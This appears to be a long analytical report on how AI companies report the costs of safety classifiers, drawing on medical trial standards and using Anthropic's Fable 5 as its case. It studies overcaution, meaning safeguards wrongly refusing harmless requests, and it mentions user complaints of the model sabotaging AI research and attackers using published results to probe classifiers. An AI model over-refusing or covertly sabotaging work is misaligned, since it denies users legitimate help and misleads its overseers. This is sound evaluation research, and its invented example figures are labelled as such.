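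The complaints are weak evidence of sabotage. Some rest on Claude admitting a mistake when a user confronted it. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* quotes Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, who points out that chatbots nearly always apologise, even when they made the right choice.

But the complaints have some basis, because Soha also reports that Anthropic has limited the AI research abilities of Fable 5.2, a later version. Arbus maintains that the limit affects only what the model can do and is not covert sabotage. Anthropic apparently imposed it through training, so it doesn't need a classifier to flag requests or a notice to appear. Measuring its effect would require comparing Fable 5.2 with a version that lacks the limit, which outsiders don't have.

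### The cuts of August and September

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier after rewriting its rules to allow more harmless uses. The company reported that, in its testing, this cut biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%. Most of the benefit should go to people with everyday health questions, students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists couldn't yet use Fable 5 for research.

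A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (2026) used the same percentage more narrowly, stating that the biology safeguards "fire 85% less often" for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If that description is correct, total biology fallbacks must have fallen by less than 85%, because research requests still fell back. For example, if research requests had caused half of the earlier fallbacks and all of those remained, the total would have fallen by 42.5%. Axios described the change more loosely, as 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions.

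The effect on all fallbacks also depends on how people use each product. An invented example shows how much a total cut for each product could reveal. Suppose that biology fallbacks fell by 85% in every product and that other fallbacks did not change. Then

total cut = 0.85 × share of fallbacks that concerned biology before the update

If all fallbacks fell by 68% in a chat app and by 8.5% on an API, biology would have made up 80% of fallbacks in the app (68 ÷ 85) and 10% on the API (8.5 ÷ 85) before the update. This gap could arise if many people asked the app about their health while programmers used the API mostly for other work. After the update, biology would still account for about 38% of the app's remaining fallbacks (12 ÷ 32).

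Anthropic also described the improvement in cybersecurity in two ways in its September announcement. It said that the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, meaning occasions when a safeguard steps in. The two descriptions are equivalent only if every intervention that disappeared was a false positive.

Part of the cut came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 may now search for software vulnerabilities, although it still may not write programs that exploit them. Under the old rules, the classifier was supposed to block these searches. Counting those blocks as false positives afterwards makes the classifier look more accurate, when Anthropic has changed what it permits. The change may well help defenders, but some of the people who now get help finding flaws will be attackers.

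Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that Anthropic saw about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early tests on Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, its app for office work. He calls these false positives in the headline but blocks in the article. He warns that the figure isn't the probability that the system will refuse a particular request. He also mentions an independent evaluation in which a defensive request, for a plan to harden an application, still went to Opus 4.8.

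The 60% and 55% reductions cannot be multiplied to conclude that only 18% of interventions remain, because the 60% covers only cybersecurity in Claude Code, while the 55% covers blocks in several products.

### Which costs a reader can work out

The unit and the baseline changed with almost every announcement.

| Date | Reported figure | Unit | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 44% refused | Claude.ai traffic | No comparison |
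| Early 2025 | Rise of 0.38 points | Conversations | Same model without classifiers |
| January 2026 | 0.05% flagged | Queries | No comparison |
| June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions | No comparison |
| August 2026 | 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
| September 2026 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Fable 5's previous safeguards |
| Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer | Blocks in three products | Fable 5.1 |

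Until June 2026, each figure showed at least roughly how often the classifiers affected people. The later figures are all percentage reductions with no starting rate. An 85% reduction in biology fallbacks could mean a drop from 4% of sessions to 0.6%, or from 0.4% to 0.06%. The launch figure doesn't give the starting rate for biology, because it is an upper limit for all subjects and products combined.

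The announcements also omit how many harmful requests the narrower classifiers let through. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no detection rate for before or after the update. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the classifier got better at separating harmless requests from harmful ones or just became more lenient. Anthropic has good reason not to publish which harmful requests get through, but an overall detection rate on a fixed test set would probably give attackers little help.

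Outsiders have tested whether Anthropic's safeguards can be jailbroken much more than they have tested how often the classifiers block harmless requests. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks for more than 1,000 hours, and the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations also attacked the safeguards. The company arranged more outside testing for Fable 5.1. Anthropic mentions no comparable outside test of false positives in its announcements. The independent evidence on false positives comes from benchmark companies that ran into the safeguards by accident and from a person who used 120 exam questions.

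Anthropic's benchmark table contains a rare direct measure of lost ability, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The 5.1-point gap is an estimate of how much Fable's stricter safeguards lowered its score, although Mythos 5.1 also has safeguards and Anthropic gives no margin of error. On another test, OSWorld 2.0, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened, and Anthropic acknowledges that these interventions probably lowered its results.

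## What do existing reporting standards require?

Anthropic chose its own unit and baseline for each announcement. Medical researchers once had similar freedom in describing a treatment's harms, and their field has spent more than twenty years trying to limit it. The newer standards for AI companies mostly cover what a model can do, so medicine is the better place to start.

### Harms in medical trials

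In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to a treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what a published report of such a trial should contain. Its 2001 version had one item on harms. Reports still covered benefits far better than harms, so in 2004 the CONSORT group issued an extension with ten recommendations on reporting them.

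*Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) lists the ten recommendations for reporting harms in randomized controlled trials. Researchers should define each adverse event, explain how and when they looked for it, and describe how they decided whether the treatment had caused it. For each group, they should report how many people withdrew because of harms, how many they included in the analysis, and the absolute risk of each adverse event by type and severity. The other recommendations cover the title and abstract, the introduction, the plan of analysis, subgroups and a balanced discussion.

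*CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) replaced the extension with changes to the main checklist. It modified 13 items, mostly to cover harms as well as benefits, and added three. Under the new items, researchers explain how they found harms they had not defined in advance, give reasons for leaving out any result, and report zero events if they looked for a harm and found none.

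The update separates harms that researchers look for systematically from those they hear about by chance. Researchers who give every participant in a trial the same insomnia questionnaire can compare the two groups. Waiting for people to mention poor sleep may reveal unexpected problems, but it can't give a reliable rate. The complaints about Fable 5 were reports of this second kind, while running the same harmless prompts through a model with and without a classifier is a systematic test.

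Some of the advice applies almost unchanged to AI. When an event can recur, such as a headache, researchers should make clear whether they counted the people who had at least one or the number of events over time. An AI company can similarly count sessions with at least one flag or flags per query. Junqueira and colleagues also recommend giving absolute and relative effects together. In their example, a trial of the drug albiglutide, 86 of 4,717 treated people had reactions at the injection site, compared with 29 of 4,715 on placebo. The risk almost tripled, but it rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Anthropic's later announcements gave only relative effects.

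Other rules are meant to stop researchers from choosing which harms to show. Junqueira and colleagues advise against reporting only the harms that affect, for example, at least 5% of participants. They also warn that broad categories can hide serious events among minor ones, as when a trial counts migraines as headaches. A count of "interventions" that combines refusals with switches to a slightly weaker model could hide the refusals in the same way.

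Timing and selection can also hide harms. Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can cause a dangerous disorder 5 to 14 days after treatment starts, and one trial looked for it only on days 1 to 5 after surgery. Other trials give everybody the drug before the study begins and exclude those who react badly, which makes the drug look safer than it would be for new patients. Of 25 trials with such a run-in period, 23 described it incompletely. An evaluator who tests a classifier only on obviously harmless requests makes a similar selection.

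Junqueira and colleagues discourage the word "safe" because readers may think a treatment causes no harm when the researchers meant only that its benefits seemed to outweigh its harms. The word is even less informative in AI research, where a "safe" answer is usually one that withholds something dangerous, regardless of whether the refusal harms the person who asked.

### How well researchers follow the medical standards

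Reporting of harms remained poor long after 2004. Hodkinson and colleagues compared seven studies that had scored almost 800 trials against the ten recommendations. None of the 41 trials of drugs for high blood pressure defined adverse events adequately, compared with 59% of the 102 drug trials in five leading medical journals. The share of trials that reported withdrawals ranged from 30% to about 70%, and the share that gave the number of people analysed for harms ranged from 17% to 84%.

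Much of this variation probably reflects differences between fields, journals and the people doing the scoring. Hodkinson and colleagues treat their results as describing reporting in general, since many of the researchers may never have tried to follow the extension. A later overview of 522 trials by Junqueira and colleagues also found that reporting improved only slightly after 2004. Individual items appeared in 9% to 69% of trials. They also cite evidence that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides.

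Recent reviews in narrower fields report similar results. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* examined 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery and found that 14 (24%) adequately defined their benefits and harms in advance. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* found that eight trials followed a median of 50% of the applicable 2022 items. Seven of the eight were published before the 2022 checklist existed, but the 2004 extension already recommended defining harms.

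One likely reason for the poor results is that the rules on harms were in a separate document. More than 500 medical journals endorse the main CONSORT checklist, but few of them endorse its extensions. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* therefore builds harms into the main checklist. Researchers must now state how they defined and assessed harms, and report "all harms or unintended events in each group". The 2010 version asked for all *important* harms, which left researchers to decide which ones were important.

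### Medical trials of AI systems

CONSORT also has an extension for trials in which the treatment includes an AI system, such as software that highlights suspicious areas during a colonoscopy. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents 14 items, each of which won at least 80% of an expert panel's votes. The items require researchers to report which version of the system they used, how they handled poor input data, how the system fitted into the trial setting, and how its output affected decisions.

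Item 19 comes closest to requiring researchers to report false positives. Under it, researchers should "describe results of any analysis of performance errors and how errors were identified", or justify not having done one. Researchers decide what counts as an error. The glossary's examples of errors include wrong predictions and failures to produce any output, so a wrongful refusal would fit. Liu and colleagues also encourage researchers to compare error rates across groups of people, but they did not make this a separate item.

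Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines*, checked 65 trials published after the CONSORT-AI extension. The median trial complied with 90% of the combined checklist of 51 items, far better than the record on harms, although only ten trials mentioned using the extension. Only 20% stated the version of the AI system, and without the version readers can't tell whether the product on sale is the one the trial tested.

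The 77% score for error analysis overstates how often trials analysed errors, because Martindale and colleagues counted an item as fulfilled if it did not apply to the trial. They conclude that analysing errors is still not standard practice. They found errors especially hard to define for AI-delivered counselling and therapy. A chatbot's reply can be subtly unhelpful without being plainly wrong, whereas the reading of a scan can be checked against a correct answer. Evaluators of over-refusal face the same difficulty when a model offers sympathy but no help.

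### STREAM and dangerous abilities

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a more specialised standard for AI developers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers how companies' system cards and similar documents report benchmark tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Its first version has 28 criteria in six categories.

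| Category | What the company should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger that the test relates to, the results that would raise or remove concern, and an example question |
| Test construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how people or models graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the methods used to get the model's best performance |
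| Model performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | The scores of human experts, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, predictions, the time allowed for review, and disagreements |

STREAM's checklist has no criterion for false positives, wrongful refusals or the cost of a safeguard. The closest criterion is whether a report specifies "the safety mitigations active during testing", which is meant to prevent underestimating how dangerous a model is. STREAM's baseline is usually the score of human experts rather than the score of an undefended model.

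These omissions make sense for a standard about dangerous abilities, but they limit how well it serves one of its aims. McCaslin and colleagues want public reports to help governments avoid both too much and too little caution. A low score on a weapons test can show that a strict safeguard is unnecessary. If the score is high, choosing how strict to make the safeguard also requires knowing how many harmless requests each setting would block.

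STREAM lets a company leave a dangerous detail out of its public report if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints a statement from that body. The same arrangement would be useful in reports on safeguards, where a company could use it for the harmful requests that get past its classifiers. Readers would still have to trust the outside body's judgment, because they couldn't repeat the analysis.

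### Three system cards compared with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then discussed the judgments, settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

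Results varied widely, even within one report. OpenAI's report at least partly fulfilled 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues also took the best example of each criterion across the three reports and found that 16 of 23 were at least partly fulfilled, eight of them fully. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. For a virology test, for example, Google published confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic published expert scores but no intervals.

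No report met the remaining seven criteria. These include giving an example question, describing fully how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may worry about helping attackers, revealing commercial secrets or letting test questions leak into training data. They recommend publishing a single question with the sensitive parts removed.

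Missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which a model must find every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1.

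All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the comparison can't show whether companies follow the standard now that they have it. Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed reports, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. All three assessors helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree with some of their scores.

### Laws, government guidance and industry tests

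Laws on advanced AI concentrate on severe harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. A wrongful refusal is very unlikely to count as a critical safety incident. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show compliance with the AI Act, also deals with severe risks. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests of dangerous abilities as a key component of the code.

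Judging by their aims, these rules don't appear to require reporting of over-refusal, but their exact wording on this point is unconfirmed. The AI Act does require developers to document a general-purpose model's energy consumption, but that figure covers the whole model, so it wouldn't show how much extra computing a classifier needs.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists false positive and false negative rates as examples of ways to measure accuracy. The framework is voluntary and does not require organisations to publish those rates.

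Industry tests can reward over-refusal. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs AILuminate, which grades chatbots by how often they give unacceptable answers to hazardous prompts. Refusing harmless requests can't lower this grade, so a system that refused everything should do well.

The table compares the standards on six items. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry, so the standard may still cover the item.

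| Standard | Harm averted | False positives | Subgroup results | Other adverse effects | Computing cost | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT Harms 2022 | Yes, as benefits | Only as a kind of harm | If analysed | Yes | No | Trial setting |
| CONSORT 2025 | Yes, as benefits | Only as a kind of harm | If analysed | Yes | No | Trial setting |
| CONSORT-AI | Yes, as benefits | As performance errors | If analysed | Yes | No, technical requirements only | Yes |
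| STREAM | No, dangerous abilities instead | No | No | No | No | Model version and active safeguards |
| EU rules | Severe risks | — | — | — | Energy use of the whole model | — |
| California and New York laws | Severe risks | — | — | — | — | — |
| NIST framework | — | Named as a measure of accuracy | — | — | — | — |
| AILuminate | Unacceptable answers to hazardous prompts | Not part of the grade | — | — | — | — |

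The medical standards cover harms in general, while the AI standards focus on danger. An AI company that followed CONSORT's approach would have to count wrongful refusals as adverse effects, but none of the confirmed standards requires a company to publish a safeguard's false positive rate or how much computing power it uses.

### Where the comparison with medicine holds and where it fails

The medical rules on definitions, denominators and selective reporting apply to AI safety interventions because they concern how to describe any harm an intervention causes. Medicine's advice on who should judge the results also applies. Under CONSORT, trial reports should state whether the people assessing harms knew which treatment each participant had received. An AI judge that treats an opening apology as a sign of safety has a similar source of bias.

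In most drug trials, the people who risk an adverse effect are also the people who might recover, whereas an AI safeguard mainly protects the possible victims of an attack while harmless users bear most of the inconvenience. Screening healthy people for disease is a closer comparison. Junqueira and colleagues advise recording even minor harms from screening, because few of the people screened have much to gain and small harms can outweigh the benefit.

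Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests, such as those in its safety margin around dangerous biology. Junqueira and colleagues consider the phrase "unintended events" meaningless, since nobody in medicine intends a harm. An AI reporting standard modelled too closely on medicine could therefore let a company omit deliberate blocks on the grounds that the classifier worked as designed.

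Models and safeguards also change much faster than drugs. Anthropic, for example, retrained Fable 5's biology classifier about two months after launch. The CONSORT-AI panel discussed systems that keep learning from new data but left them out, partly because medicine had no practical examples yet. Liu and colleagues do recommend that developers record every software change by version and keep monitoring the system after release. That advice suits AI safeguards well, since an update can greatly change the false positive rate even if the threshold stays the same.

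Attackers can use the published results of a safety evaluation to get around the safeguard, which is rarely a concern in drug trials. A list of wrongly blocked requests, for example, could help an attacker find a classifier's decision boundary, though an overall false positive rate would reveal much less.

Medical journals can also require a reporting checklist. Martindale and colleagues found a median compliance of 92% in journals that required the 2010 CONSORT checklist and 82% in journals that required none, although the stricter journals may have attracted better papers. AI companies publish their own system cards, so no editor can return them for revision.

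The lack of a control group is partly a choice, because an evaluator can send the same request through a model with and without its classifier. A patient can't take a drug and a placebo at the same time, so counting added refusals, as Sharma and colleagues did, is easier than counting a drug's adverse events. Effects on people, such as a delay or an abandoned task, are harder to study. A person who has already received help can't go back and be refused, so measuring these effects would take a randomised trial.

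Without a control group, people who leave can make a safeguard look better. Junqueira and colleagues warn of this in medicine, where those who stay on a drug may be the ones who tolerate it. Suppose a product has 1,000 users who each hold the same number of sessions. Safeguards interrupt 20% of sessions for the 100 biologists among them and 0.1% for everyone else, so the overall rate is

(100 × 20% + 900 × 0.1%) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2.1%

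If 80 of the biologists give up and leave, the rate becomes

(20 × 20% + 900 × 0.1%) ÷ 920 ≈ 0.5%

The company could truthfully announce about 75% fewer interruptions per session, even though the classifier had not changed. If it followed CONSORT's recommendation to report withdrawals caused by harms, readers could see that the rate fell because interrupted users had left, provided that the company had asked people why they left.

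## What would a complete report contain?

No AI standard examined so far requires a company to report how many users leave, but researchers and companies have already published many of the items below for one system or another.

### The items and their minimum form

A reader first needs to know what the developer tested: the type of intervention, its version, the model it protects, and the products and users it covers. Without these details, nobody can tell whether the results apply to the system on sale. A developer can keep the threshold secret if it publishes the error rates at that threshold and says how many thresholds it tried, because reporting the best of several makes a result look better than it is. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026), a paper about deciding which models to release, deals with this by fixing a shortlist in advance and dividing the permitted chance of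 error among its entries. Zero false alarms in 10,000 harmless prompts would show that a classifier's false-alarm rate is below about 0.03% if the developer tried one threshold, but only below about 0.053% if it chose the best of ten.

To show an intervention's benefit, a complete report would at least count the harmful answers to the same harmful prompts with and without the intervention, because some attacks fail even without it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, reports how often an unsafe instruction gets past the guardrail and, separately, how often the agent then completes the dangerous task.

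A complete report would give two false positive rates, one for ordinary traffic and one for harmless prompts that are hard to classify. The results of Zhang and colleagues imply that WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 harmless prompts that they class as ordinary and 78 of 100 hard ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked 1 of 100 ordinary prompts and 10 of 100 hard ones. Ho and colleagues point out that precision in live use should be calculated using the ordinary rate.

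Each rate should come with its unit, the number of items and a 95% interval. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.42% for its guardrail, or 1 of 238 harmless items. From that count, a reader can calculate that the 95% interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.3%.

A complete report should count every wrongful refusal, whichever component caused it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested an added instruction that primes the model to refuse. The instruction blocks nothing by itself, so a count of blocks would attribute no wrongful refusals to it. The model refused 39 of 100 harmless prompts with the instruction (an interval of 30% to 49%), compared with 8 without it.

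If a judge labels the answers, the report should include how often people disagree with it. In *SafeStart* (2026), a study of whether a cheaper way of running models weakens their refusals, two people labelled 587 answers without knowing which condition had produced them. They agreed on 97.3% of the answers, so their labels are a good standard for checking the judge.

Results for each task and language should include the number of harmless items, and the report should name any major language it leaves out. Companies often don't know their users' ethnicity or disabilities and shouldn't collect this information just for a report, but they can test harmless prompts that mention each group.

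For flagged users, a complete report would at least count each outcome (refusal, weaker model, delay or suspension) and say whether the user sees a notice. It would also give the number of appeals, the share that succeed and the median time to a decision. A successful appeal may reveal a false positive that reviewers had counted as a correct flag.

A complete report measures computing power, delay and lost ability against the same system without the intervention. The benchmark for embodied agents, for example, divides the average time per task with a guardrail by the time without it. But averages don't show how long the slowest requests take. In a test of *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents, 90% of checks took less than 100 milliseconds at every load tested, but the slowest 1% took longer once traffic reached 30 requests per second. A report should therefore give the median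 and 95th-percentile delay at a stated load. If it claims that an intervention doesn't reduce ability, it should also state how large a change it counts as zero. *SafeStart* treats a change as zero only if its whole 90% interval lies within 3 percentage points of zero.

The section on adverse effects should list the harms the evaluators looked for, how they looked, and what they found, including any counts of zero. It should also list the plausible harms they did not look for. Possible harms include agents that report unfinished work as done, distress after a conversation ends abruptly, and users who leave. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker who can't get a harmful answer may still be able to make a guarded system refuse other people's ordinary requests.

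After an update, the company should run the old and new versions on the same prompts, publish both absolute rates, and say whether it changed its definition of a harmful request. A ranking measure such as AUROC can't replace those rates. In the first group of tests by Shire and Kim, a check based on AUROC detected 1.9% of the cases in which an update had at least doubled or halved the false positive rate. A check that estimated the rate from stored harmless prompts detected 91.8%, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other cases.

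The report should say who ran the tests, who labelled the results, whether the labellers knew which system they were judging, and who paid them.

### A report on an invented classifier

The classifier in this example blocks requests for help with biological weapons. All the numbers in the middle column are assumptions, and those in the last column are calculated from them.

| Item | Assumed | Calculated |
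|---|---|---|
| Intervention and users | Version 2, in front of one chat model, for all users; 1,000,000 requests in a month | |
| Benefit | 100 harmful requests, 90 caught; without the classifier, the model refuses 40 of those 90 and 2 of the other 10 | Harmful answers fall from 58 to 8 |
| False positives in traffic | 500 harmless requests flagged; two reviewers labelled all 590 flags and agreed on 560 | 0.050% of harmless requests (0.046% to 0.055%); precision 15.3%; agreement 94.9% |
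| False positives on hard prompts | 60 of 2,000 flagged | 3.0% (2.3% to 3.8%) |
| By task | 10,000 biology requests, with 400 of the false alarms | About 4% in biology, 0.01% elsewhere |
| By language | 300,000 requests not in English, with 250 of the false alarms | 0.083% in other languages, 0.036% in English |
| Flagged users | Refusal with a notice; 300 of the 500 rephrased and got an answer; 40 appealed, 30 won, median wait two days | 40% got no answer; 75% of appeals succeeded |
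| Computing and delay | 4% more computing; median delay 20 ms, 95th percentile 60 ms | |
| Lost ability | 425 of 500 biology exam questions right without the classifier, 405 with it | Score falls from 85% to 81% |
| Other adverse effects | 180 of 200 harmless agent tasks completed without it, 176 with it; distress and departures not measured | Fall of 2 points, which could be chance |
| Change since version 1 | On the same requests, version 1 caught 90 and flagged 3,800 harmless ones | 87% fewer false alarms |
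| Who measured | The company; an outside group relabelled 100 flags and agreed on 94 | |

The two false alarm counts are based on the rates of 0.05% and 0.38% that Cunningham and colleagues compare, treated here as if both were false positive rates per request.

A real company would have to estimate how many requests were harmful. It could label the flagged requests, find 90 harmful ones, and divide by the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches in a test, which gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100. If real attackers are harder to catch than the test suggests, and the classifier catches only 45% of their requests, there were 200 harmful requests and the classifier missed 110.

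### Weighing the two sides

Under the break-even rule given earlier, preventing one harmful request has to outweigh about 5.6 wrongful refusals for version 2 (500 ÷ 90) and about 42 for version 1 (3,800 ÷ 90).

Those figures count requests that the model would have refused without the classifier. The classifier prevented only 50 harmful answers. If we assume that the model alone would also have refused 50 of the 500 harmless requests, the classifier added 450 wrongful refusals, and the break-even figure is 450 ÷ 50 = 9.

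Medicine has a standard way of making this comparison, which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. Decision curve analysis scores a diagnostic test by its net benefit, which *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* writes in counts:

net benefit = *TP* ÷ *n* − (*FP* ÷ *n*) × *p*ₜ ÷ (1 − *p*ₜ)

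Here *n* is the number of people tested or, in this case, the number of requests. The threshold probability *p*ₜ is the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would treat, or the lowest chance of harm at which a developer would refuse a request. It expresses how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. As *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains, a threshold of 0.1 means accepting nine false positives for each true positive.

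Net benefit is zero when *p*ₜ = *TP* ÷ (*TP* + *FP*), which is the classifier's precision. The break-even rule and net benefit are therefore the same test in different units. Version 2 is worthwhile for anyone willing to refuse requests with a 15.3% chance of being harmful, while Version 1 is worthwhile only for someone willing to refuse requests with a 2.3% chance.

The table gives the net benefit per million requests for people who place different values on preventing a harmful request. A net benefit of 65 is equivalent to stopping 65 harmful requests with no wrongful refusals.

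| Wrongful refusals that one prevented harmful request is worth (assumed) | Threshold probability | Version 2 | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | −10 | −670 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 65 | −100 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 85 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 89.5 | 86.2 |

Version 1 does more harm than good in the first two rows, while version 2 does so only in the first. For someone who considers a prevented request worth 1,000 refusals, the two versions are almost equal despite the 87% cut in false alarms.

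Decision curve analysis also compares a test with treating everybody and treating nobody. Refusing all million requests would stop the 10 harmful ones that version 2 misses, but it would also wrongly refuse 999,400 more requests, or about 100,000 for each extra harmful one stopped. Version 2 is therefore better than either having no classifier or refusing everything for anyone who would accept between 5.6 and about 100,000 wrongful refusals to stop one harmful request. That range is so wide that most people would probably accept the classifier and disagree about how strict to make it.

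The average number of wrongful refusals per harmful request caught can mislead a developer choosing between two thresholds. Suppose a stricter threshold for version 2 would catch 98 harmful requests and wrongly refuse 3,800 harmless ones (both figures are assumed). The average is 39, which may sound acceptable. But compared with the original threshold, the stricter one catches only 8 more harmful requests and wrongly refuses 3,300 more harmless ones, or about 412 for each additional harmful request caught. A developer who would accept at most 100 should keep the original threshold.

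Checks also add delay and computing cost to the 999,410 requests that the classifier doesn't flag. Vickers and colleagues account for this by choosing how many people they would put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit. If we assume a developer would accept the delay and computing cost on up to 50,000 requests to find one harmful one, the deduction is 20 per million. For someone who accepts 100 refusals per prevented request, the net benefit of version 2 falls from 85 to 65 per million.

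The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are and how many of them the classifier catches. The next table shows the number of wrongful refusals per harmful request caught, with all rates assumed.

| Harmful requests per million | 0.05% false positives, 90% caught | 0.05%, 50% caught | 0.05%, 10% caught | 0.38%, 90% caught | 0.38%, 50% caught | 0.38%, 10% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
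| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 38 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 10 | 50 | 42 | 76 | 380 |
| 10 | 56 | 100 | 500 | 422 | 760 | 3,800 |

As attackers learn to avoid the classifier, its performance moves towards the columns with 10% caught. Ho and colleagues suggest running checks only where the stakes are high, which raises the base rate among the checked items. If all 100 harmful requests concerned biology and the classifier ran only on the 10,000 biology requests, the break-even figure would only fall from 5.6 to 4.4, but 99% of requests would avoid the delay. The developer would need a cheap and reliable way to recognise biology requests, and attackers would try to disguise theirs.

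Net benefit has two weaknesses that matter more here than in medicine. It gives all harmful requests equal weight, so a developer should calculate it separately for categories such as weapons and insults. Also, a doctor usually sets the threshold after talking to the patient, but an AI company sets it for people it never consults, including the users it refuses and the possible victims of an attack. Publishing the four counts lets those people apply their own exchange rate.

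### Objections to fuller reporting

Companies can fairly object that publishing details helps attackers, since detection rates for each kind of weapon would show where a classifier is weakest. Overall counts reveal much less, and a company can round them into coarse bands. Suppose it reports only that the classifier catches 80% to 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.01% to 0.1% of harmless ones. With 100 harmful requests per million, the break-even figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 12.5. That range is narrow enough to judge whether the classifier is worthwhile against mass-casualty weapons, but not whether an update improved it, because a doubling of the false positive rate from 0.04% to 0.08% would stay inside the band.

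Outside verification, which STREAM already recommends for dangerous test details, keeps more precision. But the verifier sees only what the company chooses to share, and the company may retrain its classifier before the verifier publishes its statement.

Publishing totals only partly answers the objection that traffic is private. Totals don't expose anyone, and *Persona Guardrail* keeps only identifiers and aggregate measurements in its routine records, without the text of requests. But the paper also warns that block rates are not false positive rates, because somebody has to label the examples. A company can at least publish its flag rate, which puts an upper limit on the false positive rate without anybody reading a conversation. To learn more, it could ask users who appeal for permission to review their requests, or pay volunteers to use the product normally and share their conversations,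 though both groups may differ from ordinary users. Breakdowns by language or profession also need a minimum group size, since a table showing one flagged toxicologist in a small country could identify a person.

Reporting seems to take a modest amount of work for a large company. McCaslin and colleagues fitted their standard for dangerous-ability tests into a three-page template, and argue that a common format saves effort for teams that write reports under commercial deadlines. In the invented example, if two reviewers each spend three minutes on each of the 590 flags, they need 59 hours in total. Tests in dozens of languages would take far more work, so a company could reasonably start with the languages that produce the most flags. Most of the other numbers already exist, because a developer needs them to choose a threshold.

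The hardest objection to answer is gaming. If customers or regulators compare companies by one published rate, developers will tune their systems to it. They can loosen the classifier until it misses attacks, or redefine some wrongful refusals as intended ones. Pollanen proves a related result for model releases. Under the paper's assumptions, a team that maximises the reliability of the models it clears will always choose the strictest test, no matter how many good models that test rejects.

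Publishing the benefit and the false positives together makes the results harder to manipulate, because moving the threshold to improve one usually worsens the other. A fixed test set also helps, since a company can't redefine what counts as harmless after the results come in. But the company can train on a public set, and any fixed set gradually becomes less like what people ask. An outside group could keep the prompts secret and replace a quarter of them each year, running both the old and new sets each time. This would cost more and make comparisons over several years less exact. The company would also still see the prompts whenever the group ran them through the company's system, unless the group could test anonymously.

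### A short set for papers and a full set for products

A research group that tests a classifier on three open models has no appeals to count and no traffic to sample, so it would probably leave many rows of the full report blank. The table therefore separates what any paper can provide from what a company should provide for a product in use.

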